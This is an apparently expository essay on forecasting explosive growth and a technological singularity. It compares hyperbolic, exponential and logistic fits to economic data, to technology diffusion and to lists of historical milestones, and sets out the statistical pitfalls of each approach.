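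Hanson also ran a backtest with data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version with adjustable transitions, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth, because it dated the takeover by industry to 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, and Hanson concluded that speeds are easier to estimate than dates.

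The years since then provide another test. In the preferred version, growth at the moment of takeover is the average of the farming and industrial rates, so output should have been growing about 5.5% a year in 2020, fast enough to double in under 13 years. In Roodman's figures, the latest doubling took 19 years. Part of the gap arises because De Long's series is adjusted upward for the quality of modern goods, but Roodman's figures show no sign of the predicted acceleration.

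### How good are the ancient figures?

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so economic historians multiply estimates of population by guesses at income per person. De Long noticed that income per person and population growth rose together from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, and used that relationship to infer incomes back to one million BCE. Roodman doubts that a pattern from a period when people were escaping subsistence applies to the millennia when they were not. De Long's method implies that average income rose between the years 1 and 1000, while later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison show it falling.

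Roodman's own series has a similar weakness. Roodman fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so income per person dips across the Black Death, although historians think European incomes rose then. The population figures are also uncertain. Their margin of error is 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE, according to one database that Roodman uses to weight the observations.

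Hanson had only one population estimate between the first and last of the hunting era, which was half a million people at around 750,000 BCE. Roodman found that the area and population density in the source of that number multiply to 9.65 million. Correcting the estimate would not change Hanson's doubling time for the era much, because it comes mostly from the two end points. But the correction would contradict the idea that population grew steadily between them, because population would have been higher in the middle than at the end.

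Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found almost no evidence that growth was hyperbolic before the industrial revolution. The population figures that Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE appear to come from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted the data up to 1700, the exponent that Roodman calls B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which corresponds to plain exponential growth. Estimates of ancient output mostly reflect population estimates, so they can't independently confirm that population grew hyperbolically.

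### One accelerating curve or a few jumps

Garfinkel thinks that a single transition around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as a long acceleration. Foragers could accumulate little capital because they moved around, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles. Removing limits like these could raise growth once, even if no law connects growth to the size of the economy.

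The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel on the same page. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to measure acceleration, but said that those centuries of slow growth were also among the main evidence against a continuous acceleration, so discarding them weakens the case for both sides. He also objected that a model with three exponentials has more adjustable values, which makes a good fit less impressive, and that growth since 1500 looks much more like a smooth acceleration than a switch between two exponentials. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a clean switch, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas had raised population after 1500, a boost unlikely to recur.

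Roodman pointed out that much of Garfinkel's case was against a B of exactly 1, although any value above zero produces a singularity, and Garfinkel accepted this. The table above also partly addresses the concern about data quality, since raising or lowering the early figures moves the date by only a few years. But Roodman raised or lowered them all together, which can't show whether the estimates contain a smooth pattern that the real economy never had. Bad ancient data therefore weaken the claim that growth has accelerated regularly for ten thousand years much more than they affect the date, which depends mainly on recent growth.

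Roodman's backtests favour the jumps, at least for the industrial revolution. In reply to Garfinkel, Roodman wrote that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and that these may all be over. The objection to Hanson's version is that it has no mechanism. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that industry was already growing two million years ago. Hanson's looser interpretation is that a new mode becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain scale.

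The dispute matters more for when growth might speed up again than for whether it might. Garfinkel suggests that someone who believed in two past jumps and knew nothing else should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. But that person couldn't date the next jump from the past ones alone.

### What would make growth accelerate again

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the change in family size explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. An equation that Li and colleagues take from growth economics shows how:

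dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

A is the level of technology and E is research effort. The higher β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The higher λ is, the more progress extra effort produces. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology leads to m% more research effort, so that E is proportional to A^m. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λm−β). Growth is hyperbolic if λm is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λm is smaller.

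In Roodman's illustrative economy, research effort is a fixed share of output and λ is 1. Output (Y) is technology (A) multiplied by capital, people and skills, with these last three each raised to the power 0.3 and natural resources fixed. If capital, people and skills all grow in step with output, Y is proportional to A × Y^0.9, and therefore to A¹⁰. This makes m equal to 10, so growth explodes if β is below 10. Roodman's adaptation of American research data for 1930 to 2015 gives a β of about 4.

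If richer people no longer have more children, population is no longer part of the feedback. Y is then proportional to A × Y^0.6, and m falls to 2.5, which is below 4. In this economy, the change in family size alone ends hyperbolic growth, even though ideas are no harder to find.

Machines that could do people's work would let the supply of labor grow with output again, because an economy with more output can build more machines. The added capital would raise output, which would in turn lead to more capital. Davidson's report describes this loop as the usual route to explosive growth in economic models. Trammell and Korinek review this literature and find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research. Automating research alone might not be enough to do so.

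If AI systems do all the research on their own software, research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so m is 1 and the condition is that λ exceeds β. Tasks that only people can do may keep m lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), m settles at the smaller of two numbers, one for how fast effective computing power grows and one for how fast the remaining human tasks stop being a constraint. Help from the rest of the economy can raise m again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth explodes if feedback between fields of research and feedback from higher output to research budgets together outweigh diminishing returns.

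λ may not stay constant either. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out, the standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Research that has to happen in sequence would break that rule, although the article still considers a technological explosion probable.

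The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that explosive forecasts depend on "knife edge conditions", since slightly weaker returns would produce ordinary growth instead. Explosive forecasts are sensitive in this way, but so are forecasts of steady growth. When technology depends on its own past progress, a constant growth rate requires λm to equal β exactly, and nobody has explained why the two should be equal.

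The predicted date is sensitive to small changes in the difference between λ and β. Suppose AI systems do all software research and software quality is doubling every year. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, the singularity is about seven years away. If it exceeds β by 0.1, the singularity is 14 years away. If λ is 0.1 less than β, progress slows down and there is no singularity.

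## Fitting an S-curve and finding its midpoint and ceiling

Explosive growth requires feedback that stays strong. If the feedback weakens as growth nears a limit, growth follows an S-curve, which at first looks almost exactly like an exponential. Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, the founder of a forecasting consultancy, have argued about this for years. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), their dispute is almost entirely about whether human progress is exponential or only the middle of an S-curve. To settle this from data, a forecaster has to estimate the curve's midpoint and ceiling.

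### Fitting the curve as a straight line

The forecaster must first choose between a cumulative series and a level series. A cumulative series adds up everything so far, such as all the oil ever pumped. A level series gives the current amount, such as the number of internet users or this year's oil output. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, recommends cumulative sales for a new product, because its market eventually fills up, and current levels for the internet or world population.

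An S-curve could be fitted to Microsoft's cumulative revenue if the company is a passing phenomenon, or to its yearly revenue if it is permanent. In the first case yearly revenue rises and falls in a bell shape, and in the second it levels off. Modis preferred the bell shape and thought Microsoft might have earned half of its eventual total revenue by 2007, which would have put yearly revenue at its peak.

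The choice between cumulative and yearly data also changes what the midpoint means. On a cumulative curve it is the date when yearly output peaks, while on a yearly curve it is the date when yearly output rises fastest. Because each cumulative value includes all the earlier ones, a cumulative series looks smooth almost regardless of how yearly output varies, so a close fit to one is weaker evidence than it seems.

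The ceiling K comes next. A share of the population cannot exceed 100%, but it may stop well short of that. Modis's 2005 fit to internet adoption put the ceiling at about 72%, according to *Making AI Inevitable*. Once K has a value, the logistic equation can be rearranged as

ln(x/(K − x)) = r(t − m)

The fraction is the growth already achieved divided by the growth still to come. Its logarithm rises in a straight line with slope r and crosses zero at the midpoint m, where the two amounts are equal. The forecaster therefore computes this logarithm for every data point, fits a straight line to the results, and reads off r and m.

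The table applies the transformation to a series with a true ceiling of 100, an r of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 6.

| Year | x | Transformed, K = 60 | Transformed, K = 100 | Transformed, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | −2.46 | −3.00 | −3.72 |
| 2 | 11.9 | −1.39 | −2.00 | −2.76 |
| 4 | 26.9 | −0.21 | −1.00 | −1.86 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 1.61 | 0.00 | −1.10 |

With the right ceiling, the values rise by exactly 1 every two years, forming a straight line. The line bends upwards if the ceiling is too low and downwards if it is too high. A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can therefore try many ceilings and keep the one that gives the straightest line.

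The usual regression formulas calculate errors for the slope and midpoint as if the assumed ceiling, K, were correct. In the table, the best straight line crosses zero, which marks the midpoint, in year 3.9 if K is 60 and in year 8.4 if K is 200. The forecaster should therefore repeat the fit for every plausible ceiling and report how far the midpoint moves.

Direct nonlinear least squares uses a computer to search for the K, r and m that best fit the untransformed data. It can also handle a data point above the ceiling, where the logarithm is undefined.

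The two methods give the data points different weights. An error of 1% of the ceiling moves the transformed value by 0.21 when x is at 5% of the ceiling, but by 0.04 at the midpoint. Early points therefore have much more influence on the straight-line fit. This weighting is appropriate if early errors are roughly proportional to x, as they often are. Direct least squares suits errors that have the same absolute size throughout.

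### Why early data leave the ceiling open

A logistic curve equals its initial exponential multiplied by 1 − x/K, where x is the curve's current value and K is its ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, the curve is therefore 5% below that exponential, and many historical series have larger errors than that. The forecaster must also estimate the exponential from the same data.

The ceiling is no easier to detect from the growth rate. As a logistic curve with an r of 0.5 rises from 1% to 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate falls from 49.5% a year to 47.5%. If each data point has an independent error of 5%, measured growth from one year to the next has an error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than that fall.

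The next table shows three logistic curves with the same early growth, again with an r of 0.5.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 7.13 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 35.3 | 42.9 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 129.2 |
| Midpoint | year 9.2 | year 10.6 | year 13.8 |

In year 4, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes x by less than 7%. But it moves the midpoint by only 4.6 years. If early growth follows Ae^(rt), the midpoint is the date when this exponential would have reached K:

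m = ln(K/A)/r

Doubling the ceiling therefore delays the midpoint by one doubling time of the early growth (ln 2/r, or 1.4 years here), so a forecaster can be very unsure of the ceiling and still know the midpoint fairly well.

That advantage depends on fast growth. With an r of 0.05, doubling the ceiling delays the midpoint by 14 years, and a tenfold increase in the ceiling delays it by 46. For the world economy, whose latest doubling took 19 years, the midpoint would be almost as hard to estimate as the ceiling.

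In an Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the errors by generating 10,000 artificial series with a known ceiling, a growth rate r of 0.3 and about 10% noise in the early values. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median straight-line estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value, and half the estimates were between 20% and 55%. The median midpoint estimate was three years too early, which matches the formula (ln(1/0.4)/0.3 = 3.1 years). The growth rate estimates had almost no bias.

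Direct least squares gave a median ceiling of 70% of the true value, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 20% of the true value to 20 times it. The comparison favours the straight-line method because Wagenvoort generated the noise in the form that method assumes. But the downward bias also appeared with other kinds of noise, and lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

Modis corrects for the bias by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling "within reason". Wagenvoort generates artificial series with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how much fits to these series underestimate the ceiling, and scales up the original estimate accordingly. In simulations, this brought the median estimate at 5% of the curve close to the true ceiling, but half the estimates were still spread between 60% and 125% of it. The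 correction also requires the forecaster to know what kind of noise the data contain.

Taking more measurements of the early curve does not replace waiting for later data. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the software found no solution by direct least squares from 16 noisy points that ended at or before the midpoint, and adding points over the same stretch did not help. The estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 times the true value with data up to 88% of the ceiling, and from 0.90 to 1.18 with data up to 95%. The test was harsh because the noise was several times larger than the earliest values. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier refitted one noisy curve as data arrived and found the right curve only once the data began to level off.

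### The forecasting record

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, conclude that S-curve forecasts tend to be poor unless the data cover both sides of the midpoint. In one test, they simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the true midpoint, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of each forecast. A curve with its midpoint near the present has a ceiling of about twice the current level, so they suggest treating early ceiling estimates as lower bounds.

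In another test, they estimated an S-curve's ceiling 500 times, each time from five noisy points before the midpoint. The true ceiling was 1. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. They take this as evidence that knowing the process helps. It probably does, but this test is weak evidence because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value. Individual estimates also varied more when the growth rate was known.

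The real cases Sandberg and colleagues discuss are forecasts that failed. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose. A July 2020 paper predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, less than a tenth of the number recorded by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. These cases show that S-curve forecasts can fail badly, but not how often, because Sandberg and colleagues did not collect successes in the same way. Some of the oil forecasts also did not use S-curves.

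*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, with Alain Debecker, 1994) gives a more favourable rule, based on about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20% with 90% confidence. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, contrasts this study with some forecasters' view that no estimate of the ceiling can be trusted before the series reaches its midpoint. The rule accounts for noise in a logistic series, but not for the possibility that the series follows some other curve.

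The required accuracy is also hard to judge. When Modis updated a fit to American AIDS cases after ten years, some official figures for the original years had changed by up to 80%. Even a perfectly recorded series can fluctuate around its curve, as the number of Nobel prizes did when the Second World War interrupted the awards from 1940 to 1942. Modis's forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. Modis considered this bad luck because it was within the 95% margin of error, but also reported that later data had invalidated some excellent fits.

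For example, Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, used data up to 2018 to forecast cumulative American oil production from fracking, which releases oil by breaking up shale rock. The data covered an estimated 30% of the curve. Modis gave the ceiling an error of 30% and put the midpoint in February 2021, plus or minus a year and a half, both with 95% confidence. The fitted curve implied that yearly output would peak in 2021 and fall to 2,037 million barrels by 2025.

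By December 2025 the Permian Basin alone was producing shale oil at a rate of about 2,190 million barrels a year, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). Modis had forecast total American output of 2,900 million barrels for 2025. The actual total was a record of about 4,960 million, or 13.6 million a day, according to EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026).

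Modis described the fit for conventional oil as exemplary, with data covering 85% of the curve and a stated error of 2.8% on the ceiling. He expected output of 1,075 million barrels in 2020 and less every year after. Yet nearly 1,600 million barrels remain for 2024 after subtracting the shale output in EIA's *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Production from Shale and Tight Formations* from the total. A few hundred million extra barrels hardly change a total built up over a century, so a cumulative fit can have a very accurate ceiling and still forecast yearly output poorly.

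The best evidence that S-curves can forecast comes from Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They collected data on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and ran backtests at several stages of growth. Once a technology had reached 5% of its final level, their forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead.

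This is compatible with the poor results from simulations because the study used one curve shape for all the technologies and started with plausible ranges for growth, noise and the ceiling, rather than fitting each series in isolation. In the thesis version of the study, forecasts became less accurate when Wagenvoort removed most of that prior information, and more accurate when the starting ranges reflected roughly how far a technology had already spread.

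The result applies to technologies that go on to complete an S-curve. Every technology in the set had reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling, which leaves out those that failed early. A forecaster working in real time also doesn't know when a technology is at 5% of its ceiling. Wagenvoort's 90% range for solar power is 0.3% to 14% of its ceiling. The paper's 90% range for solar output in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold spread. The range for wind power, whose growth has already begun to slow, is 4 to 17.

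### Asymmetric and stacked curves

A logistic curve is symmetrical, so growth slows after the midpoint in the same way that it sped up before it. Many technologies take longer to level off than they took to rise. The Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825, allows for this:

x = Ke^(−e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the date of fastest growth, when x has reached only 37% of its ceiling. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve is more flexible, because an extra number β determines how soon growth slows:

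dx/dt = rx(1 − (x/K)^β)

When β is 1, this is the logistic equation, and as β approaches zero, the curve approaches a Gompertz curve. Wagenvoort and colleagues found that a β of about 2/3 worked well across the technologies they studied, which means growth is fastest at 46% of the ceiling.

If a technology is growing fastest today, the logistic curve puts its ceiling at 2 times today's level, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve at 2.15 times and the Gompertz curve at 2.72 times. Although the Gompertz curve gives the highest ceiling at this point, its forecasts from early data were too low. In a backtest on a larger set of 154 technologies, its median forecast made at 5% of the final level was about 42% too low. In the main set, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve beat the logistic at every forecasting distance from that stage, although the difference was much smaller.

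If several technologies follow logistic curves with different speeds and dates, their combined curve can look like a Gompertz curve. A good fit to an overall measure of technology is therefore poor evidence about how the individual technologies grow.

A forecaster can also add several S-curves together, each with its own ceiling, speed and midpoint. This suits a series in which one technology takes over as another levels off. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models AI development this way. Each extra logistic curve adds three adjustable numbers, so it nearly always improves the fit to past data.

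Modis used a second curve for American oil because fracking was a distinct process with its own production figures. World energy use seemed to contain two or three smaller S-curves, but Modis fitted a single one to make the long-range forecast more reliable. A sensible rule is to add a curve only when it represents a separate process or improves forecasts of data left out of the fit.

Modis also has a rule for timing successive S-curves, which follow one another most smoothly when the new one reaches 3% of its ceiling as the old one reaches about 90%. If both have the same r, their midpoints are about 5.7/r apart, or 11 years when r is 0.5. Modis found this spacing by working out when the growth rates of successive curves would add up to a regular wave. The rule is advice on when to introduce a replacement, so it can't predict when the next technology will arrive.

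A stack of curves fitted to the past also leaves out technologies that have yet to appear. American oil output closely followed a bell shape until about 2008, when its cumulative curve was 80% complete, and then fracking reversed decades of decline. A fitted ceiling is at most the limit of the processes already in the data, so even a series that is clearly levelling off may start to grow quickly again.

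### Is natural growth logistic?

Modis regards the logistic curve as a natural law, which would give it more authority than an equation that happens to fit. Modis starts with a species that multiplies and competes for limited resources. Its growth is proportional to the number already present and to the room left, which gives the logistic equation. Modis adds that no natural niche has ever remained partly filled under natural circumstances, and that products and technologies compete in a similar way. Even if no species or niche is obvious, a good fit over a large part of the curve can be a reason to assume logistic growth.

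Sandberg and colleagues reply that the slowdown need not be logistic. In their example, growth is exactly exponential until x reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Such curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until x reaches 0.5, so even unlimited perfect data from before that point wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. Any exponential can be the start of many different S-curves. Fitting a logistic gives a definite ceiling, but that ceiling comes from the choice of equation.

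This can happen in practice when early adopters differ from later ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in populations where 10% of people differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Early buyers of a technology may similarly reveal little about whether everyone else will want it.

Modis's reference to natural circumstances also makes the law hard to test. Natural circumstances include every type of event that occurred during the period the data cover. A nuclear war would therefore excuse a failed forecast, but new products from competitors would not if competitors had also launched products during that period. Modis calls shale oil a "mutation", which explains why the earlier curve failed, but nobody could have used that explanation to correct the forecast beforehand.

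Energy forecasting gives further reason for doubt. In the 1970s the physicist Cesare Marchetti used logistic curves to model how coal, oil and gas replaced one another, and the model fitted more than a century of data well. The fuels' shares began to depart from it in the mid-1960s, but supporters long dismissed the differences as temporary. Modis, who accepts that the model is no longer valid, obtained new straight lines by using data from 1965 onward and grouping coal with oil, and gas with hydroelectricity.

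These lines put the combined share of wind, solar, geothermal, biomass and waste at 5.4% of the world's energy in 2050. The median forecast by Wagenvoort and colleagues, which also assumes S-curves, has solar power alone producing about 85 petawatt-hours that year, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today.

Better information about the ceiling has to come from outside the series. A disease can't infect more people than there are. If each infected person would infect three others in a population that mixes at random, herd immunity begins once two thirds have caught it. This estimate is uncertain early in an epidemic, when nobody yet knows how many people each case infects.

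## Fitting lists of milestones in the history of life and technology

Forecasters can count barrels of oil or infected people, but technological change as a whole has no obvious unit. Some forecasters therefore count turning points, such as the origin of life, the first stone tools, writing, the steam engine and the internet. The earliest of these are billions of years apart and the latest only decades apart. Extending the pattern forward seems to show when the gaps will shrink to zero.

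Most of this work belongs to Big History, which treats the cosmos, life and human society as a single history. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire describe a 2020 book whose contributors disagree about the same trend. Some see an approaching singularity, some see growth towards a limit, and some see no pattern. Kurzweil, Korotayev and Modis reached opposite conclusions from the same list of milestones, which Modis published in 2002.

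### From 302 events to 28 milestones

Modis combined thirteen timelines, containing 302 events in all, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer. He sorted the events into time bins that are wider for earlier periods, looked for clusters, and gave each cluster roughly the average date of its events. This produced 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to one dated 1995 that covers the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

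In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis acknowledges several weaknesses in the data. He had filled one timeline with his own guesses and supplied the dates for another, and the other sources heavily influenced both. Some events came from an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class. Only one timeline, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", gave dates for the whole period.

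Modis then needed a quantity to which he could fit a curve. He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. All 28 milestones were among the most important events in history, so he treated them as equally important. If I is that common importance and ΔT is the time to the next milestone, the change each one brings is

ΔC = I/ΔT

Modis calls this change complexity. With I set to 1, the industrial revolution, which came 123 years before modern physics, has a complexity of 1/123, or 0.008. Modern physics, which came 50 years before the next milestone, has a complexity of 0.020. The milestone of 1950, which covers nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA, has a complexity of 0.022. The latest milestone has no value until another one follows it.

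This measure contains no information about complexity beyond the dates. Modis's 2003 version of the list dates techniques for starting fire to 19,200 years before the present and agriculture to 11,000. His 2012 version swaps these two dates, which doesn't change any of the curves.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic fits

Kurzweil plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line, which he takes as evidence of exponential acceleration. His singularity date of 2045 comes from projections of computing power, and he uses the milestones only to support his broader claim that technology is continuing a very old trend.

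The list does not show steady exponential growth. Kurzweil says the rate of major change is "doubling every decade". If it had always doubled that fast, it would have risen more than 100,000-fold between the industrial revolution and 1950. The intervals between milestones on the list shrank only from 123 years to 45 over that period, so the rate rose less than threefold.

Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, points out that the pattern is hyperbolic. He borrowed a step from the physicist Alexander Panov and converted each interval into a milestone rate by dividing one by its length. He then searched for the singularity date that gave the closest fit, and obtained

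milestone rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. By this formula, major changes arrived about once every thousand years around the time of Christ and about once a century around 1800.

The R² is less remarkable than it looks, because the intervals range from six billion years to 45 years, and over so wide a range even large errors barely lower it. The curve is off by 30% or more for four of the 26 intervals. For example, the list has about 1.6 million years between the first stone tools and the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, while the curve gives 1.1 million.

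The 2.054 in Korotayev's formula means that the intervals between milestones roughly halve each time. If each interval is exactly half as long as the one before, the current interval and all later ones add up to twice the current interval, so the time left until the singularity is always twice the current interval. The milestone rate is one divided by the current interval, which equals 2/(t* − t).

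Modis also tried an exponential, but he fitted it to the milestone number (1, 2, 3 and so on) instead of the date, because recent milestones are too close together to fit an exponential or logistic curve in calendar time. In his fit, each interval between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, which makes the curve a hyperbola in calendar time, like Korotayev's. It implies a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The two curves are nearly the same, with singularity dates a few years apart.

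Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, suggest a mechanism for the acceleration of milestones. In their model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, and longer combinations succeed less often. As a result, each new milestone multiplies the rate at which further milestones occur by the same factor, which they estimate at 1.67 for Modis's list. The rate therefore grows exponentially with the number of milestones and hyperbolically with time.

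Modis himself prefers a logistic curve. Total complexity, again plotted against milestone number, follows an S-curve, and the complexity that each milestone adds follows a bell curve. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) reports that 50.1% of the growth was complete in 1990. After the midpoint, each milestone adds less complexity than the one before, so the intervals between milestones get longer.

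The table shows when the next five milestones after the internet should arrive. Modis calculated the dates for the exponential and logistic curves. The dates for Korotayev's curve come from applying his formula one interval at a time, starting in 1995.

| Milestone after the internet | Modis's exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola | Modis's logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2011 | 2033 |
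| Second | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2024 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2026 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2027 | 2515 |

The logistic fits the data up to 1995 only slightly better than the exponential, mainly because the exponential implies a wait of about 29 years after the 1950 milestone and the actual wait was 45. Modis called such differences in fit "weak arguments" and gave more weight to the curves' forecasts, since by 2012 he saw no candidate for the milestone that the exponential had predicted for 2009.

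None of the curves indicates what the milestones will be. Modis suggested a cluster of advances including AI and robotics for 2033, and "teleportation or creation of life" for 2078. Boyer's timeline had ended with two undated future milestones, the second being the disappearance of humans.

### LePoire's nested curves

LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, combines acceleration and saturation in one equation. It squares the y(1 − y) of the logistic equation, where y is the fraction of the ceiling that growth has reached:

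dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

While y is small, 1 − y is close to 1, so growth is nearly hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate peaks when y reaches a third of its ceiling, and the speed of growth peaks when y reaches half. Growth then slows, so y never becomes infinite.

LePoire divides history into three phases that began about 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago. Information was stored in DNA in the first phase, in brains in the second and in writing in the third. Each phase contains about six smaller transitions, each about three times faster than the one before, so each phase is roughly a thousand times shorter than the previous one. LePoire found a similar nesting in fundamental physics, where successive subfields follow their own S-curves within a larger one. He suggests that a first step covering about a sixth of a problem is large enough to define the problem but small enough to be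 manageable, though he says the reason for the number of steps is unknown.

Much of the regularity comes from rounding. LePoire's transitions start 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago, and the earlier dates repeat this pattern with more zeros. For instance, he puts the industrial transition 150 years ago, while Modis puts it 223 years before 2000. Dates counted back from the present in this way also converge on the present, regardless of when the list is made.

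LePoire takes 2000 as an example midpoint, rather than estimating one from these dates, and imagines later history as a mirror image of earlier history. In that case, change would be about as fast in the 21st century as in the 20th, and slower in later centuries. He adds that nobody knows whether the pattern will continue.

### Explosion or slowdown in 2029

Korotayev's curve rises to infinity in 2029, but he expects change to slow. His main reason is that world population has already stopped following its own hyperbolic curve, which had nearly the same singularity date. He thinks the milestone rate has probably begun to slow as well, and cites other researchers who find that scientific and economic growth has weakened in recent decades.

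This may be right, but it does not follow from the milestones, because the fitted equation contains nothing that could slow growth. Korotayev has to rely on other evidence for the slowdown. If the slowdown began decades ago, 2029 is not the date of the turning point.

Bellina and colleagues go further and deny that the date predicts either an explosion or a slowdown. Their model has a singularity only when time is continuous. If new combinations appear in fixed time steps, the number of milestones stays finite at every date, much as in Ord's argument about AI systems that take a minimum time to build their successors. The model also leaves out resource limits and other outside causes of a slowdown, so it cannot show when one will come. They consider a reliable estimate of the singularity date "almost impossible" because the statistical errors are so large.

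They also object to treating the milestones and world population as one process. The population hyperbola describes the number of people, while the milestone hyperbola describes the rate at which new milestones arrive. In their model, population grows through interactions between pairs, whereas milestones come from combinations of any size. Korotayev could reply that more people produce more milestones, but Yakovenko found that population has followed its hyperbola only since about 1700, which gives little support to a law covering four billion years.

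### Panov's separate list

Korotayev's best argument that the pattern is real comes from a second list, which Panov compiled in Moscow while Modis worked in Geneva. Neither knew of the other's project. Modis relied on English-language sources and Panov mostly on Russian ones, and they had none in common. Panov's list contains 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc and the spread of global information networks in 1991.

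The lists differ considerably. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven. Only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date on both. Yet when Korotayev fitted a curve to Panov's list, he got 1.886/(2027 − t), again with an R² of 0.999. Korotayev had doubted many of the events and dates on both lists, and says he began to take them seriously only after seeing how closely the two equations agreed.

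The agreement between the two curves rules out copying, but it is weaker evidence for a law of history than Korotayev suggests. Both curves are simple hyperbolas because the intervals on both lists shrink by a roughly constant factor. The numerator depends on how finely the compiler divides history. It is 2 if each interval is half as long as the one before, and 1.5 if each is a third as long. Both lists also have one milestone in 1950 and the next in the 1990s, and these late entries largely determine the date at which each curve ends.

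The two-year difference also means little because changing the method moved the date far more than changing the list did. Panov himself analysed the same events by another method and found a singularity in 2004, a shift of 23 years.

The two lists share no sources, but they are still not independent in the way that two measurements can be. Both include the Cambrian explosion, the extinction of the dinosaurs, early stone tools, agriculture, the fall of Rome and the industrial revolution. These are the standard divisions of natural and human history, and Russian and Western textbooks teach many of the same ones. Both compilers also looked back from about the year 2000.

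### Hindsight and the choice of events

People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so the entries in a list of memorable events might get closer together over time even if history did not speed up. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber noticed that the intervals between notable events seem to shrink to zero within the next few decades, and asked whether this reflects how people remember the past. A related essay, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), suggests that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to exponentially longer stretches of the past.

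This rule alone produces Korotayev's equation. Suppose people remember one great event from 8,000 years ago, one from 4,000 years ago, one from 2,000 and so on. Each interval is half the time from its first event to the present, so the milestone rate is 2 divided by that time. The rate therefore follows a perfect hyperbola with its singularity at the present day. Someone compiling such a list in any century would find a singularity in their own time, and if the latest events on the list were slightly too far apart or too old, the fitted date would fall a little in the future.

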